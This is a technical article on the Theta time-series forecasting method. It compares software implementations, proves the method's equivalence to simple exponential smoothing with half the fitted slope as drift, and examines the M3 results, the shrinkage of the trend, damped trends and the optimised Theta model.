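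The seasonality test in statsmodels resembles the original but omits the factor of 2 in front of the squared autocorrelations. This lowers the cut-off, so the program classifies more series as seasonal. For the 120 months of straight growth, r_12 has to exceed 0.45 instead of 0.62. Taking first differences before the test would remove most of the autocorrelation that comes from a trend or unit root, but this option is off by default. The program uses multiplicative adjustment unless the data or the estimated indices include zero or negative values, in which case it uses additive adjustment.

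Nixtla, which makes the StatsForecast package, gives the original test formula in *Standard Theta Model* but uses additive adjustment in its example on monthly milk production. The package also includes AutoTheta, which fits several Theta models and keeps the one with the lowest mean squared error, according to Nixtla. A user who selects AutoTheta may therefore not get the classical method.

Darts skips the seasonality test whenever the user supplies a seasonal period, so entering 12 for a monthly series forces an adjustment even if the series isn't seasonal. It also accepts any θ except zero. With θ = −1, the trend weight 1−1/θ equals 2, and the forecasts change at twice the fitted slope. By contrast, statsmodels rejects any θ below 1.

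The packages also differ in the series from which they estimate α, although their documentation gives this little attention. The standard functions in forecast, fable, statsmodels and Darts never build Z(2). They apply SES to the adjusted data and add a trend term:

F_{n+h} = ℓ_n + (1−1/θ)B_n[h − 1 + (1−(1−α)^n)/α]

Here ℓ_n is the SES level of the adjusted data. For the small series with α = 0.5, θ = 2 and a starting level of 10, the level is 15 and the forecast for period 6 is 15 + 0.5×1.7×1.9375 = 16.65, the same as before. So for a given α and matching starting levels, the shortcut and the original routine give the same forecast.

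The two forecasts can differ when the program has to estimate α, because the adjusted data and Z(2) may give different estimates. For the small series, the forecast for period 6 is 17.85 with α estimated from the adjusted data and 17.21 with α estimated from Z(2).

On longer series the gap is likely to be much smaller. Darts has a second function, FourTheta, which does build the theta line, and its documentation describes the two functions as equivalent when the lines and their combination are linear. But on a well-known series of monthly airline passenger numbers, with θ = 2, the first forecast is 442.73 from Theta and 443.39 from FourTheta, probably mainly because their estimates of α differ.

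### A reversed formula in the statsmodels notebook

The tutorial notebook for statsmodels, which shares the title *The theta model* with the original article, contains an error that could mislead anyone who programs the method from it. It gives the smoothing equation as

ℓ_t = (1−α)Y_t + αℓ_{t−1}

This puts the weight 1−α on the newest value, where SES normally puts α. Swapping the weights would be harmless if the rest of the notebook followed the same convention, but its forecast formula does not. For very large θ and a long series, that formula adds approximately

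B_n(h − 1 + 1/α) = B_n(h + (1−α)/α)

to the SES level. This is exactly the shortfall of ordinary SES on a series that climbs by B_n every period, so the formula works only if α is the weight on the newest value. For example, with α = 0.8 and a rise of 1 per period, ordinary SES settles 0.25 below the latest value and the formula adds h + 0.25, which gives the correct forecast. With the weights reversed, the level settles 4 below the latest value, and every forecast is 3.75 too low.

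The program applies the weights correctly, so its forecasts are unaffected, but a reader who copied the notebook's equation could get very poor forecasts. In the notebook's example on US personal consumption, the estimated α is 0.9999. The reversed equation would give each new quarter a weight of about 0.0001, so the level would hardly move from its starting value over 162 quarters.

The labels in the notebook's printed results are also off by one row. For US housing starts, 0.617 is printed beside "b0", the notebook's symbol for the slope, but it is α. The slope, −0.919, is in the row above, beside "Parameters".

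## Why the classical method equals simple exponential smoothing with drift

Hyndman and Billah proved in *Unmasking the Theta Method* that, once any seasonality has been removed, the classical method gives the same forecasts as SES with a drift of half the fitted slope. Most packages can therefore skip Z(2). They first circulated the proof as a working paper in June 2001, a year after the original article on Theta.

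### Splitting the forecast of Z(2)

Z(2) is twice the data minus the fitted line:

Z_t(2) = 2Y_t − (A_n + B_n t)

SES is linear, so for a given α the SES level of Z(2) is twice the SES level of the data minus the SES level of the fitted line. This requires the three starting levels to be related in the same way, as they are when SES starts each series at its first value.

Let ℓ_n be the last SES level of the data and s_n the last SES level of the fitted line. The classical forecast is then

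F_{n+h} = ½[A_n + B_n(n+h)] + ½(2ℓ_n − s_n) = ℓ_n + ½[A_n + B_n(n+h) − s_n]

The last bracket is the difference between the extended line and the SES forecast of that line. SES forecasts a rising line too low, and the classical method adds half of that shortfall to the SES forecast of the data.

The shortfall has a simple formula. Let g_t be the gap between the fitted line and its SES level in period t. Each period the line moves B_n further away, and SES then closes a share α of the distance:

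g_t = (1−α)(g_{t−1} + B_n), with g_1 = 0

The gap is (1−α)B_n in period 2, [(1−α) + (1−α)²]B_n in period 3, and so on. Adding up this geometric series gives

g_n = B_n[1/α − 1 − (1−α)^n/α]

By period n+h the line has risen by another hB_n. Half of g_n + hB_n, added to the SES level of the data, gives the result:

F_{n+h} = ℓ_n + (B_n/2)[h − 1 + 1/α − (1−α)^n/α]

In the example with α = 0.5, SES applied to the fitted line ends at 14.81, while the line reaches 18.1 in period 6. Adding half the difference, 1.65, to the SES forecast of the data, 15, gives a forecast of 16.65. The formula gives the same result, because its bracketed term is 0 + 2 − 0.0625 = 1.9375 and 15 + 0.85×1.9375 = 16.65.

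### What each term does

The term h − 1 adds half the fitted slope for every period after the first.

The term 1/α covers the first forecast period and corrects for the lag of SES. On a long series that climbs steadily, the SES level is (1−α)/α periods of growth behind the latest value. The first forecast is one period after that value, so the total is 1/α periods. When α = 1, there is no lag and the term is 1. When α = 0.1, the term is 10, so the first forecast is five full slopes above the SES level.

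The last term, (1−α)^n/α, allows for the start of the series, where SES has not yet fallen behind. It matters only when α is small and the series is short. For α = 0.1 and 19 observations, the median length of a yearly M3 series, the term is 1.35 and lowers the first bracket from 10 to 8.65. With the same α and 115 observations, the median length of a monthly M3 series, it is below 0.0001.

The statsmodels notebook *The theta model* prints these components for the logarithm of US housing starts. The estimated slope is −0.000432 a month and α is 0.670. The full trend component, before the program halves it, is −0.000645 for the first month, which is the slope divided by α. Each later month adds another −0.000432. The SES component stays at 6.964.

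The lecture slides *The Theta Method* give the same formula but add that smaller values of α dampen the trend, which the formula does not support. The forecasts change by B_n/2 per period whatever α is, and a smaller α makes the correction larger at every horizon to offset the longer lag of SES.

The classical method adds only half the correction, so its forecasts are too low for a series that rises in a straight line. For the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 with α = 0.5, SES forecasts 16.13 for period 6 and the classical method forecasts 18.06. The line continues to 20, so the classical method's error is exactly half that of SES. The next section covers whether half the correction is a sensible choice for real data.

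### SES with drift as a state space model

A state space model describes a series through quantities that nobody observes directly, here the level, and through random errors. Fiorucci and colleagues write SES with drift in this form:

Y_t = L_{t−1} + b + ε_t

L_t = L_{t−1} + b + αε_t

L_t is the level, b the drift and ε_t the error, which has mean zero and is uncorrelated with earlier errors. Each period, the level changes by b plus α times the latest error. Substituting ε_t = Y_t − L_{t−1} − b into the second equation gives L_t = αY_t + (1−α)(L_{t−1} + b), the usual updating rule for SES with drift. This is also Holt's method with the slope weight β set to zero, which keeps the slope constant.

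If ℓ*_0 is the starting level of SES on Z(2), the forecasts agree at every horizon when

b = B_n/2 and L_0 = (ℓ*_0 + A_n)/2

These conditions make L_t the average of the fitted line and the SES level of Z(2) in every period:

L_t = ½(A_n + B_n t + ℓ*_t)

The formula holds at t = 0 by the choice of L_0. If it holds at t−1, substituting ℓ*_t = αZ_t(2) + (1−α)ℓ*_{t−1} and Z_t(2) = 2Y_t − (A_n + B_n t) into the right-hand side gives αY_t + (1−α)(L_{t−1} + B_n/2). This is the updating rule for SES with drift, so the formula also holds at t. The classical forecast h steps past the end of the data is L_n + hB_n/2.

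In the example, ℓ*_0 = 10.4 and A_n = 7.9, so the starting level is 9.15 and the drift is 0.85. The table shows both calculations with α = 0.5.

| Period | Data | Fitted line | SES level of Z(2) | Average of line and SES level | Level of SES with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.60 | 10.40 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.30 | 11.55 | 11.43 | 11.43 |
| 3 | 11 | 13.00 | 10.28 | 11.64 | 11.64 |
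| 4 | 15 | 14.70 | 12.79 | 13.74 | 13.74 |
| 5 | 17 | 16.40 | 15.19 | 15.80 | 15.80 |

Adding the drift of 0.85 to the last level gives 16.65 again, followed by 17.50 and 18.35.

Hyndman and Billah use a simpler starting rule. They set ℓ*_0 to the first value of Z(2), which makes L_1 equal to Y_1, so the first error is zero, as in the table. Fiorucci and colleagues give the more general condition, which works for any starting level, including one that a program estimates.

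The equivalence also survives the estimation of α. In any period, the one-step error of SES with drift is

Y_t − L_{t−1} − B_n/2 = ½[Z_t(2) − ℓ*_{t−1}]

which is half the one-step error of SES on Z(2). In period 4 of the example the errors are 2.51 and 5.03. Halving every error divides the sum of squares by four and leaves its minimum in the same place. A program that searches perfectly will therefore choose the same α and equivalent starting levels with either method.

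This does not apply to the shortcut that several packages use, which estimates α without a drift. Plain SES can follow a trend only through a larger α, which is why the α estimated for the small series was higher from the data than from Z(2). The fable help page *Theta method* describes Theta as equivalent to SES with drift, which is correct for a given α.

### The link to ARIMA models

Autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models are the other main family of statistical models for single series. They describe a series, often after differencing, in terms of its past values and past errors. An ARIMA(0,1,1) model differences the series once and uses one past error and no past values. Plain SES corresponds to this model, as Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues note.

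With drift, the link follows from subtracting the equation for Y_{t−1} from the equation for Y_t. The difference contains L_{t−1} − L_{t−2}, which the level equation says is b + αε_{t−1}. The result is

Y_t − Y_{t−1} = b + ε_t − (1−α)ε_{t−1}

A shock therefore moves the series by its full size when it arrives. In the next period, a share 1−α of the shock disappears, and the remaining share α is permanent. At α = 1, every shock is fully permanent and the model becomes the random walk with drift.

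The same equation gives a third way to calculate the forecast. In the example, the latest value is 17 and its one-step forecast was 14.59, so the last error is 2.41. Adding the drift to the latest value and subtracting half of that error gives 17 + 0.85 − 1.20 = 16.65.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, used this link to build a simpler method related to Theta that needs neither theta lines nor a regression. Their method subtracts half the average change between observations from every change, then fits a first-order moving-average model to what remains. The forecast is the latest value, plus half the average change for each period ahead, plus a correction for the last error.

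For the small series, the average change is 1.75, while the fitted slope is 1.7. Using the average change gives a drift of 0.875. With the moving-average coefficient set to match α = 0.5, the forecast for period 6 is 16.70, compared with 16.65 from the classical method. The two forecasts could differ more when the first or last observation is unusual.

### What the equivalence covers

The proof concerns point forecasts, meaning single predicted values. The original method does not model random errors, so it does not imply any particular range of uncertainty. SES with drift implies one only if its assumptions about the errors are accepted. A later section covers the resulting intervals.

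The equivalence result covers only the classical method, which uses θ = 0 and θ = 2 with equal weights. It does not cover forecasts that replace SES with Holt's method on Z(2), or the straight line with a curve.

Adding more lines does not necessarily break the equivalence with SES with drift. Suppose a forecaster gives Z(0), Z(1) and Z(2) a weight of one third each, and forecasts the last two by SES with the same α. The weighted lines add up to the original data, and because SES is linear, the forecast is SES with a drift of one third of the slope. In the example it is (18.10 + 15.00 + 15.19)/3 = 16.10, the same as 15 + (1.7/3)×1.9375. With any number of curved lines, the drift is the slope times the weight on the straight line, provided that the curved lines share the same α, the starting levels match and the weighted lines add up to the data. If the forecaster estimates a separate α for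 each line, the forecast is an average of several SES forecasts plus a trend, which in general no single SES with drift can reproduce.

The drift has to be recalculated when new data arrive. If the sixth value is 24, the fitted slope rises from 1.70 to 2.54. Running the classical method again with α = 0.5 gives a forecast of 22.00 for period 7. SES with drift, updated with the new value but still using the old drift of 0.85, gives 21.17. To keep the two forecasts equal, the forecaster has to recalculate both the drift and the starting level each time a value is added.

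The model also doesn't explain why the drift should be half the slope. If a series followed SES with drift b, its expected value would rise by b every period, and the fitted slope B_n would on average equal b. Someone who believed the model would therefore estimate the drift as B_n, not half of it. Fiorucci and colleagues point out that A_n and B_n are functions of the data, not parameters of the Theta method. The half comes from the weights on the two theta lines, and any justification for it has to come from outside the model.

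### The check on the M3 data

Fiorucci and colleagues ran both methods on all 3,003 M3 series and describe their study as the first to show the equivalence in practice. They also programmed a third version, the standard Theta model, which adds the trend term to SES on the data, as in the formula above, but includes that term while estimating α and the starting level. The table gives the sMAPE in per cent.

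| Version | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Theta | 16.74 | 9.23 | 13.83 | 4.93 | 13.05 |
| SES with drift of B_n/2 | 16.72 | 9.23 | 13.87 | 4.93 | 13.08 |
| Standard Theta model | 16.73 | 9.24 | 13.85 | 4.93 | 13.06 |

All three have an overall MASE of 1.16. Algebraically, their sMAPE figures should be identical too, and the paper attributes the remaining gaps to imperfect optimisers. Its programs estimated the parameters with the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which tries several sets of values, moves towards those with smaller errors and stops when the improvement becomes negligible. It can stop before reaching the best values, and its result depends on the starting values.

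The searches did begin in different places. The program used the same first guess for the starting level in both classical Theta and SES with drift, but under the matching condition, the starting level of SES with drift should lie halfway between the starting level for Z(2) and A_n. In the small example, 10.4 in one method corresponds to 9.15 in the other. On a short series, different pairs of α and starting level may fit almost equally well, so the two searches can easily end with slightly different forecasts.

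These results test the software more than the theorem, which does not depend on data. They also help explain an earlier finding. The 2012 chapter *The theta model* reported a small advantage for Theta over SES with drift on the quarterly and "other" series. When Fiorucci and colleagues applied the two-line method to the same groups, its results matched those of SES with drift to two decimal places, so the advantage probably came from different settings or estimation choices.

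Results from separate programs vary more. On the yearly M3 series, Castle and colleagues obtained an sMAPE of 16.72% with their version of SES using half the slope as drift, while Hyndman and Billah had reported 16.62%. Castle and colleagues list starting conditions, parameter limits and the quantity minimised as general reasons why exponential smoothing estimates differ. Because two programs for the same method can differ by 0.10 points, a gap of that size between different methods is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

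### A known model or a wider family?

Hyndman and Billah concluded that the method "can be expressed much more simply". On this view, an old technique with an unusual drift succeeded in the M3 competition, and the theta lines are a roundabout way of calculating the same forecasts. A forecaster who wants to improve the method should then study the drift and the smoothing weight.

People close to the method were slow to accept the equivalence in full. A 2015 paper by Fioruci and colleagues, one of whom had worked with the inventors, called SES with drift "an approximation" of Theta and cited the inventors' conference chapter for this. The word had some basis, because the original proof used one particular starting rule and the inventors' M3 entry used other settings for everything except the monthly data. But the equality is exact for the two-line method, and a year later most of the same team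 proved it for any starting level. The inventors, Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos, now agree, and their 2019 paper with Spiliotis says that Hyndman and Billah "have proven" the equivalence.

How much of the Theta method the proof describes is still disputed. Nikolopoulos regards the two-line version as just one use of a much more flexible method, but he credits *Unmasking the Theta Method* with sustaining interest until the next large set of results appeared in 2008 and 2009.

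Some of those results reverse the relationship. Thomakos, writing in the survey by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, treats SES with drift as one of several known forecasts that Theta can represent. Another is the forecast from a first-order autoregressive model, which expects a series to move part of the way back to its mean. In his version the trend function can be a constant μ, and the forecast for the next period becomes

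θY_n + (1−θ)μ

This is the autoregressive forecast, with θ as the share of the distance from the mean that persists.

If the trend function is instead a straight line with slope μ, another of his formulas gives

Y_n + θ(Y_n − Y_{n−1}) + (1−θ)μ

Here the predicted next change is a weighted average of the latest change and the long-run slope, as in an ARIMA(1,1,0) model with drift. This model uses the previous change where SES with drift uses the previous error. In *The Theta Model in the Presence of a Unit Root*, Thomakos and Nikolopoulos (2009) found that the best theta forecast is the same as an ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast in two of the cases they studied. The published version, *Fathoming the Theta Method for a Unit Root Process*, examines a single theta line instead of the usual two.

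These examples show that the theta framework is wider than SES with drift. They also give Hyndman and Billah's side some support, since each of these special cases is again a model that forecasters already knew. The wider the definition becomes, the less the M3 result supports it, because the inventors' success on the monthly series came from one member of the family and the other members need their own evidence of accuracy. For the member that succeeded, SES with half the fitted slope as drift fully describes the point forecasts.

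## When half the fitted slope forecasts better than all or none of it

A forecaster who knew the true drift of a series would use all of it. In practice, forecasters must estimate the drift from noisy data, and shrinking the estimate, by multiplying it by a share k between 0 and 1, can improve the forecast. The classical Theta method is equivalent to SES with half the fitted slope as drift, so it uses k = ½ for every series. Whether this helps depends on how large the noise in the slope is relative to the drift.

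### The cost of too much trend and too little

Suppose the data follow a random walk with drift:

Y_t = Y_{t−1} + μ + ε_t

Here μ is the true drift, and the shocks ε_t are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The forecaster has a slope estimate b, which is right on average and has variance V, and forecasts Y_n + hkb. The error is then h(μ − kb) plus the sum of the next h shocks. Those shocks are independent of b, so the expected squared error is

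hσ² + h²[(1−k)²μ² + k²V]

Nobody can avoid the first term. Inside the bracket, (1−k)²μ² is the cost of leaving out part of a real trend, and k²V is the cost of projecting noise. The share that minimises their sum is

k = μ²/(μ² + V)

The bracket equals μ² with no trend, V with the full slope and (μ² + V)/4 with half the slope. Half the slope therefore forecasts better than no trend when V is below 3μ², and better than the full slope when V is above μ²/3. It is never the worst of the three, because its value is half the average of the other two. If the series has no drift, halving the slope reduces the bracket from V to V/4.

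### How noisy the slope is

*Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) shows that V is about 6σ²/(5n) for a least-squares line through a random walk. This is much larger than the usual regression formula gives, because the formula assumes independent errors around the line. In a random walk, each shock shifts every later value, so a few shocks can tilt the whole series. In one of the paper's simulations, with 100 observations, a drift of 2.5% and shocks of 5%, the reported standard error of the slope averaged 0.043 percentage points, but the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.51 points, about twelve times as much.

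For the same reason, a significance test is a poor way to decide whether to include the trend. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that a straight line "explains" about 44% of the variation in a random walk with no drift, regardless of the series' length. It also reports that the conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend.

For example, suppose σ = 5μ, so a typical shock is five times the drift. Then V is 30μ²/n and the best share is n/(n+30). The table gives the bracketed term in units of μ².

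| Observations | Best share | Cost with no trend | Cost with half the slope | Cost with the full slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 19 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.58 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 44 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 90 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 115 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Half the slope is the best of the three choices for series of roughly 10 to 90 observations. The gain in overall accuracy is modest because most of the forecast error comes from future shocks. With 19 observations, the median length of a yearly M3 series, and a forecast six years ahead, error in the trend adds 38% to the unavoidable squared error with the full slope, 24% with no trend and 15% with half. Halving the slope lowers the root mean squared error by about 8% compared with the full slope and 3% compared with no trend.

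The range in this illustration depends heavily on its assumptions. In general, it runs from 0.4(σ/μ)² to 3.6(σ/μ)² observations. When σ/μ is 2, as in Clements and Hendry's simulation, the range is only about 2 to 14 observations, and the best share at 100 observations is 0.95. When σ/μ is 10, the range is 40 to 360 observations.

Recording the same process more often does not make the drift easier to estimate. If σ = 5μ in yearly data, the monthly drift is a twelfth as large, but the monthly shocks shrink only by a factor of √12. The range of series lengths for which half the slope forecasts better than all or none of it becomes 120 to 1,080 months, still 10 to 90 years. A typical monthly M3 series, with 115 observations, would fall just short of this range, so ignoring the trend would be slightly better than halving it.

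The calculation also assumes that every shock is permanent, so the best starting point is the latest value. If the data follow SES with drift and α is below 1, the same conditions on V hold, except that h − 1 + 1/α replaces h on a long series. But only a share α of each shock is permanent, so V is multiplied by roughly α². At α = 0.5 and σ = 5μ, the range drops to about 3 to 22 observations. The range is even narrower if the series fluctuates independently around a fixed line. V is then close to 12σ²/n³, where σ is now the standard deviation around the line. If σ is again 5μ, V lies between μ²/3 and 3μ² only for series of 5 to 9 observations.

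A better slope estimate would also need less shrinkage. Canjels and Watson (1994), in *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors*, compare the fitted slope with the average change between observations. For a random walk, the average change has only five sixths of the fitted slope's variance, which would move the range in the example to roughly 8 to 75 observations. When deviations from the line fade, the fitted slope is the better estimate. They also estimate growth in real GDP per person for 128 countries from post-war data, and most of the confidence intervals are wide. Noise as large as the example requires is therefore plausible, at least for short economic series.

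One half is not special in general, because the best share depends on μ. The forecaster doesn't know μ, and estimating the share from the same short series would add noise, which a single fixed share avoids. For a collection of series, the best common share follows the same formula, with μ² and V replaced by their averages. That share is exactly one half if noise makes up half of the average squared fitted slope. The M3 result is compatible with something like this, but nobody chose one half by such a calculation, and the competition scored percentage errors, not squared errors.

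### The theory for series with a unit root

*Fathoming the Theta Method for a Unit Root Process* (Thomakos and Nikolopoulos, 2014) assumes a series with a unit root and a trend. It derives the θ for a single theta line that gives the forecast with the smallest expected squared error.

With a trend of μ per period, the forecast is again the one from Thomakos's passage in the survey by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues:

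F_{n+1} = Y_n + θ(Y_n − Y_{n−1}) + (1−θ)μ

Here θ is the share of the latest unusual change that the forecaster expects to recur. Write each change as μ + u_t. The forecast error is u_{n+1} − θu_n, and its expected square is

σ_u²(1 − 2θρ + θ²)

where σ_u² is the variance of u_t and ρ is the correlation between one u and the next. The minimum is at θ = ρ. This is the optimal value in the article, the first-order autocorrelation of the innovations (its term for the u_t), and it accounts for the match with ARIMA(1,1,0) noted earlier.

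In the series 10, 12, 11, 15, 17, the changes have an autocorrelation of about −0.50. The forecast for period 6 is 18.63, slightly below the 18.75 given by the random walk with drift, because the last change was slightly above average.

The article also gives optimal weights for two theta lines. Thomakos and Nikolopoulos had shown in their 2009 working paper that the best combination of two standard lines is the same as the single best line, which fits the averaging rule for theta lines. With weight ω on θ = 0 and 1−ω on θ = 2, the combined coefficient is 2(1−ω), which equals ρ when ω = 1 − ρ/2. If the changes are uncorrelated, the straight line gets all the weight and the forecast is Y_n + μ. Equal weights would give θ = 1 and repeat the latest change.

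This theory does not explain the halved slope. The working paper includes a proof that standard theta forecasts have the smallest possible mean squared error when the innovations are uncorrelated. But for a random walk with a known, nonzero drift, the best forecast includes the whole drift, while the classical method with α = 1 adds only half the fitted slope. Using less than the whole drift makes sense only if μ is uncertain or the drift changes.

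The single line is not ideal for the process behind SES with drift either. If α = 0.5, successive changes have a correlation of −0.4, so the optimal θ is −0.4. Even with that θ, the one-step squared error is 5% higher than that of SES with the correct drift, because one past change cannot fully replace the smoothed level.

The two researchers nevertheless offer the theory as an explanation for the M3 result. In the working paper's abstract, they write only that the results "potentially explain" the method's very good performance, but in the survey Thomakos later writes that the work explained it. Nikolopoulos and Thomakos connect the theory to M3 in *The θ-legacy* by saying that many M3 series have unit roots. That may well be true, but unit roots would not by themselves put Theta ahead of ARIMA models, Holt's method or the random walk with drift, which can all handle them too. The article's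 tests on M3 data use the yearly series, for which the inventors did not enter the classical two-line routine.

### Halving compared with damping

The damped trend also projects less than the full slope, but the reduction depends on the forecast horizon, h. The share of an undamped trend that remains is (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)/h.

| Horizon | Half the slope | Damped, φ = 0.9 | Damped, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
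| 1 | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 6 | 50% | 70% | 49% |
| 12 | 50% | 54% | 31% |
| 18 | 50% | 42% | 22% |

The best share of the fitted slope in the shrinkage calculation does not depend on the forecast horizon h. Doubt about the size of a constant drift is therefore a reason to reduce the slope by the same proportion at all horizons. The reason for damping, which reduces the slope more at longer horizons, is that the trend itself may end.

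In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, McKenzie and Gardner (2010) built a model in which the current slope b survives each period with probability φ and otherwise drops to zero before the latest shock gives it a new value. The probability that today's slope is still in force j periods from now is φ^j, so the expected contribution of the trend over h periods is (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)b, the same as in the damped forecast. A run of similar slopes lasts φ/(1−φ) periods on average, which is 4 for φ = 0.8 and 9 for φ = 0.9.

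They changed their view of their own method because of the model. They had thought of the damped trend as a good approximation to a linear trend at short horizons and an improvement on it at long horizons, where a straight line must eventually fail. They now regard the changing slope as the more realistic description and the straight line as an approximation to it at short horizons.

If trends do end in this way, half the slope is too little at first and too much later. Eighteen periods ahead, the classical method adds nine times the fitted slope, while damping with φ = 0.8 adds just under four times the current slope. The slopes also differ, because Theta fits its slope to the whole history and the damped trend normally uses a recent one.

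In their later paper on M3, Gardner and McKenzie add a second explanation, that the damped trend is flexible. Fitting its three parameters often reduces it to a simpler method. With starting values from the first five observations, the full damped trend fitted best in only 43% of the series. SES with a damped drift, where an early trend gradually dies out, fitted best in another 25%, and SES with a constant drift in 2%. With starting values from the whole fitting period, the three shares were 28%, 24% and 12%.

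A constant drift, then, was rarely the best fit, but the only constant drift among the options was the full starting slope, not half of it. The flexibility also didn't produce better forecasts than Theta. Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend had an average sMAPE of 13.5% or 13.8%, depending on the starting values, compared with about 13.1% for the classical Theta method as Fiorucci and colleagues programmed it. These results come from separate programs, but the gap is several times the differences that software alone produced in the earlier checks.

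### Telephone circuits: a hard case for the half

The shrinkage formula implies that halving the fitted slope should do badly when the trend is strong and steady, and a set of telephone data provides a test. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008), in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*, re-examined 261 monthly series counting the circuits of a given type in service in different localities of one US state. Each series has 71 observations and no seasonality. About two thirds decline steadily, a quarter reverse direction early on, and the remaining 25 or so have jumps and other breaks.

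The researchers forecast up to 18 months ahead from months 23, 31, 38, 45 and 53. For SES with drift, they estimated the drift together with α and the starting level. For Theta, they fixed the drift at half the fitted slope and estimated the other two. They also tried discarding the data before an early reversal, and minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones to reduce the influence of outliers. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a percentage of the actual value, over all 18 horizons.

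| Method | All data, squared errors | Trimmed data, squared errors | Trimmed data, absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SES with estimated drift | 7.37 | 7.10 | 6.23 |
| Damped trend | 7.82 | 7.24 | 6.84 |
| Holt's linear trend | 8.10 | 7.92 | 7.37 |
| Theta | 8.47 | 7.60 | 7.57 |

In Gardner and Diaz-Saiz's results, Theta came last in two of the three comparisons. Holt's method did worse on trimmed data with squared errors, which contradicts their statement that Theta is the worst method whatever the data or fitting rule. The robust trend, a random walk whose drift is based on the median change, had the best result, 6.19%. SES with drift nearly matched it, partly because the estimated α was 1 in about 40% of cases, which makes SES with drift a random walk with drift too.

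A simple case shows why these data are so unfavourable to a halved slope. Suppose the monthly shocks are only as large as the drift, σ = μ. With 23 observations, V is about 0.05μ² and the best share is 0.95. The trend-related squared error is 0.26μ² with half the slope and 0.05μ² with all of it, a ratio of five that grows to eleven by month 53. Halving the slope also omits more of the trend at longer horizons, reaching nine months' worth at 18 months ahead. In the last column's version of the test, Theta's error one month ahead was 1.25%, only slightly above the 1.17% for SES with drift, but at 18 months the errors were 14.25% and 11.73%. The damped trend could do better because φ can move close to 1 when a trend persists.

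Part of Theta's deficit comes from how it estimates the drift, not from the halving. Switching from squared to absolute errors cut the error of SES with drift by 0.87 points, because it gave better estimates of the drift. Theta's error fell by only 0.03 points, because its drift still came from a least-squares line. With squared errors on the same trimmed data, the gap between the two methods is 0.50 points instead of 1.34. The study did not test the full least-squares slope as a fixed drift, which would have isolated the effect of halving it. The 261 series are also similar, come from one state and mostly fall together, so they are much weaker evidence about forecasting in general than 261 unrelated series would be.

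## The optimised Theta model: one coefficient sets the weight of the trend

Hyndman and Billah argued that forecasters should estimate the drift from the data, and Gardner and Diaz-Saiz agreed, based on their telephone results. The optimised Theta model (OTM) takes a similar approach within the Theta framework. It keeps the straight line Z(0), but the forecaster estimates the coefficient of the second line separately for each series, allowing any value from 1 upwards.

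### From a fixed half to a variable weight

The weights that rebuild the data are 1−1/θ on the straight line and 1/θ on Z(θ). With the same weights on the forecasts of the two lines, the OTM forecast is

F_{n+h} = (1−1/θ)[A_n + B_n(n+h)] + (1/θ)ℓ_n(θ)

where ℓ_n(θ) is the last SES level of Z(θ). At θ = 2 this is the classical method.

SES is linear, so for a given α and matching starting levels, ℓ_n(θ) = θℓ_n + (1−θ)s_n. As before, ℓ_n is the SES level of the data and s_n is the SES level of the fitted line. Substituting this into the forecast gives

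F_{n+h} = ℓ_n + (1−1/θ)[A_n + B_n(n+h) − s_n]

The last bracket is the amount by which SES, applied to the fitted line, falls short of that line. Plain SES corrects none of this shortfall, the classical Theta method corrects half, and OTM corrects a share equal to the trend weight, 1−1/θ.

At θ = 1, the trend weight is zero and Z(1) is the original series, so the forecast is plain SES. Larger values of θ give the long-term trend more weight. The table uses the series 10, 12, 11, 15, 17 with α = 0.5, and starts SES at the first value of each theta line.

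| θ | Trend weight | SES forecast of Z(θ) | 1 period ahead | 5 ahead | Slope of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 15.19 | 16.65 | 20.05 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 15.39 | 17.20 | 21.73 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 15.78 | 17.64 | 23.08 | 1.36 |
| infinity | 1.00 | no limit | 18.29 | 25.09 | 1.70 |

The weight of the trend rises more slowly as θ increases. Raising θ from 1 to 2 raises the weight from 0 to 0.5, and it approaches 1 as θ grows further. Estimates of 50 and 5,000 give almost the same forecasts, because their trend weights are 0.98 and 0.9998. The trend weight is therefore a better number to report than θ.

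With an infinite θ, the forecast for period 6 is 18.29, which is 0.19 above the regression line's 18.10. As θ grows, the SES forecast of Z(θ) grows and its weight shrinks at the same rate, so their product approaches 0.19, the SES level of the residuals. At this extreme, OTM extends the fitted line and adds an SES forecast of how far the series currently lies from it.

### The state space form

Fiorucci and colleagues write OTM as a model with a random error ε_t in each period:

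Y_t = μ_t + ε_t

μ_t = ℓ_{t−1} + (1−1/θ)[(1−α)^{t−1}A_n + ((1−(1−α)^t)/α)B_n]

ℓ_t = αY_t + (1−α)ℓ_{t−1}

Here μ_t is the one-step forecast of Y_t. In period 1 the square bracket equals A_n + B_n, the value of the fitted line in that period. After that, the A_n term shrinks towards zero and the coefficient of B_n rises towards 1/α, which gives the same correction for the lag of SES as in the classical method.

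The level in this model starts at ℓ_0 = ℓ*_0/θ, where ℓ*_0 is the starting level for SES on Z(θ). For the small series with θ = 2, it starts at 10.4/2 = 5.2, only about half of the first observation, and the rest comes from the straight line. The level then moves through 7.6, 9.8, 10.4 and 12.7 to 14.85. Adding the trend term for period 6, which is 1.80, again gives a forecast of 16.65.

For h periods ahead, the forecast is

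F_{n+h} = ℓ_n + (1−1/θ){(1−α)^n A_n + [h − 1 + (1−(1−α)^{n+1})/α]B_n}

This looks different from the formula that the software packages use because the two start the level in different places.

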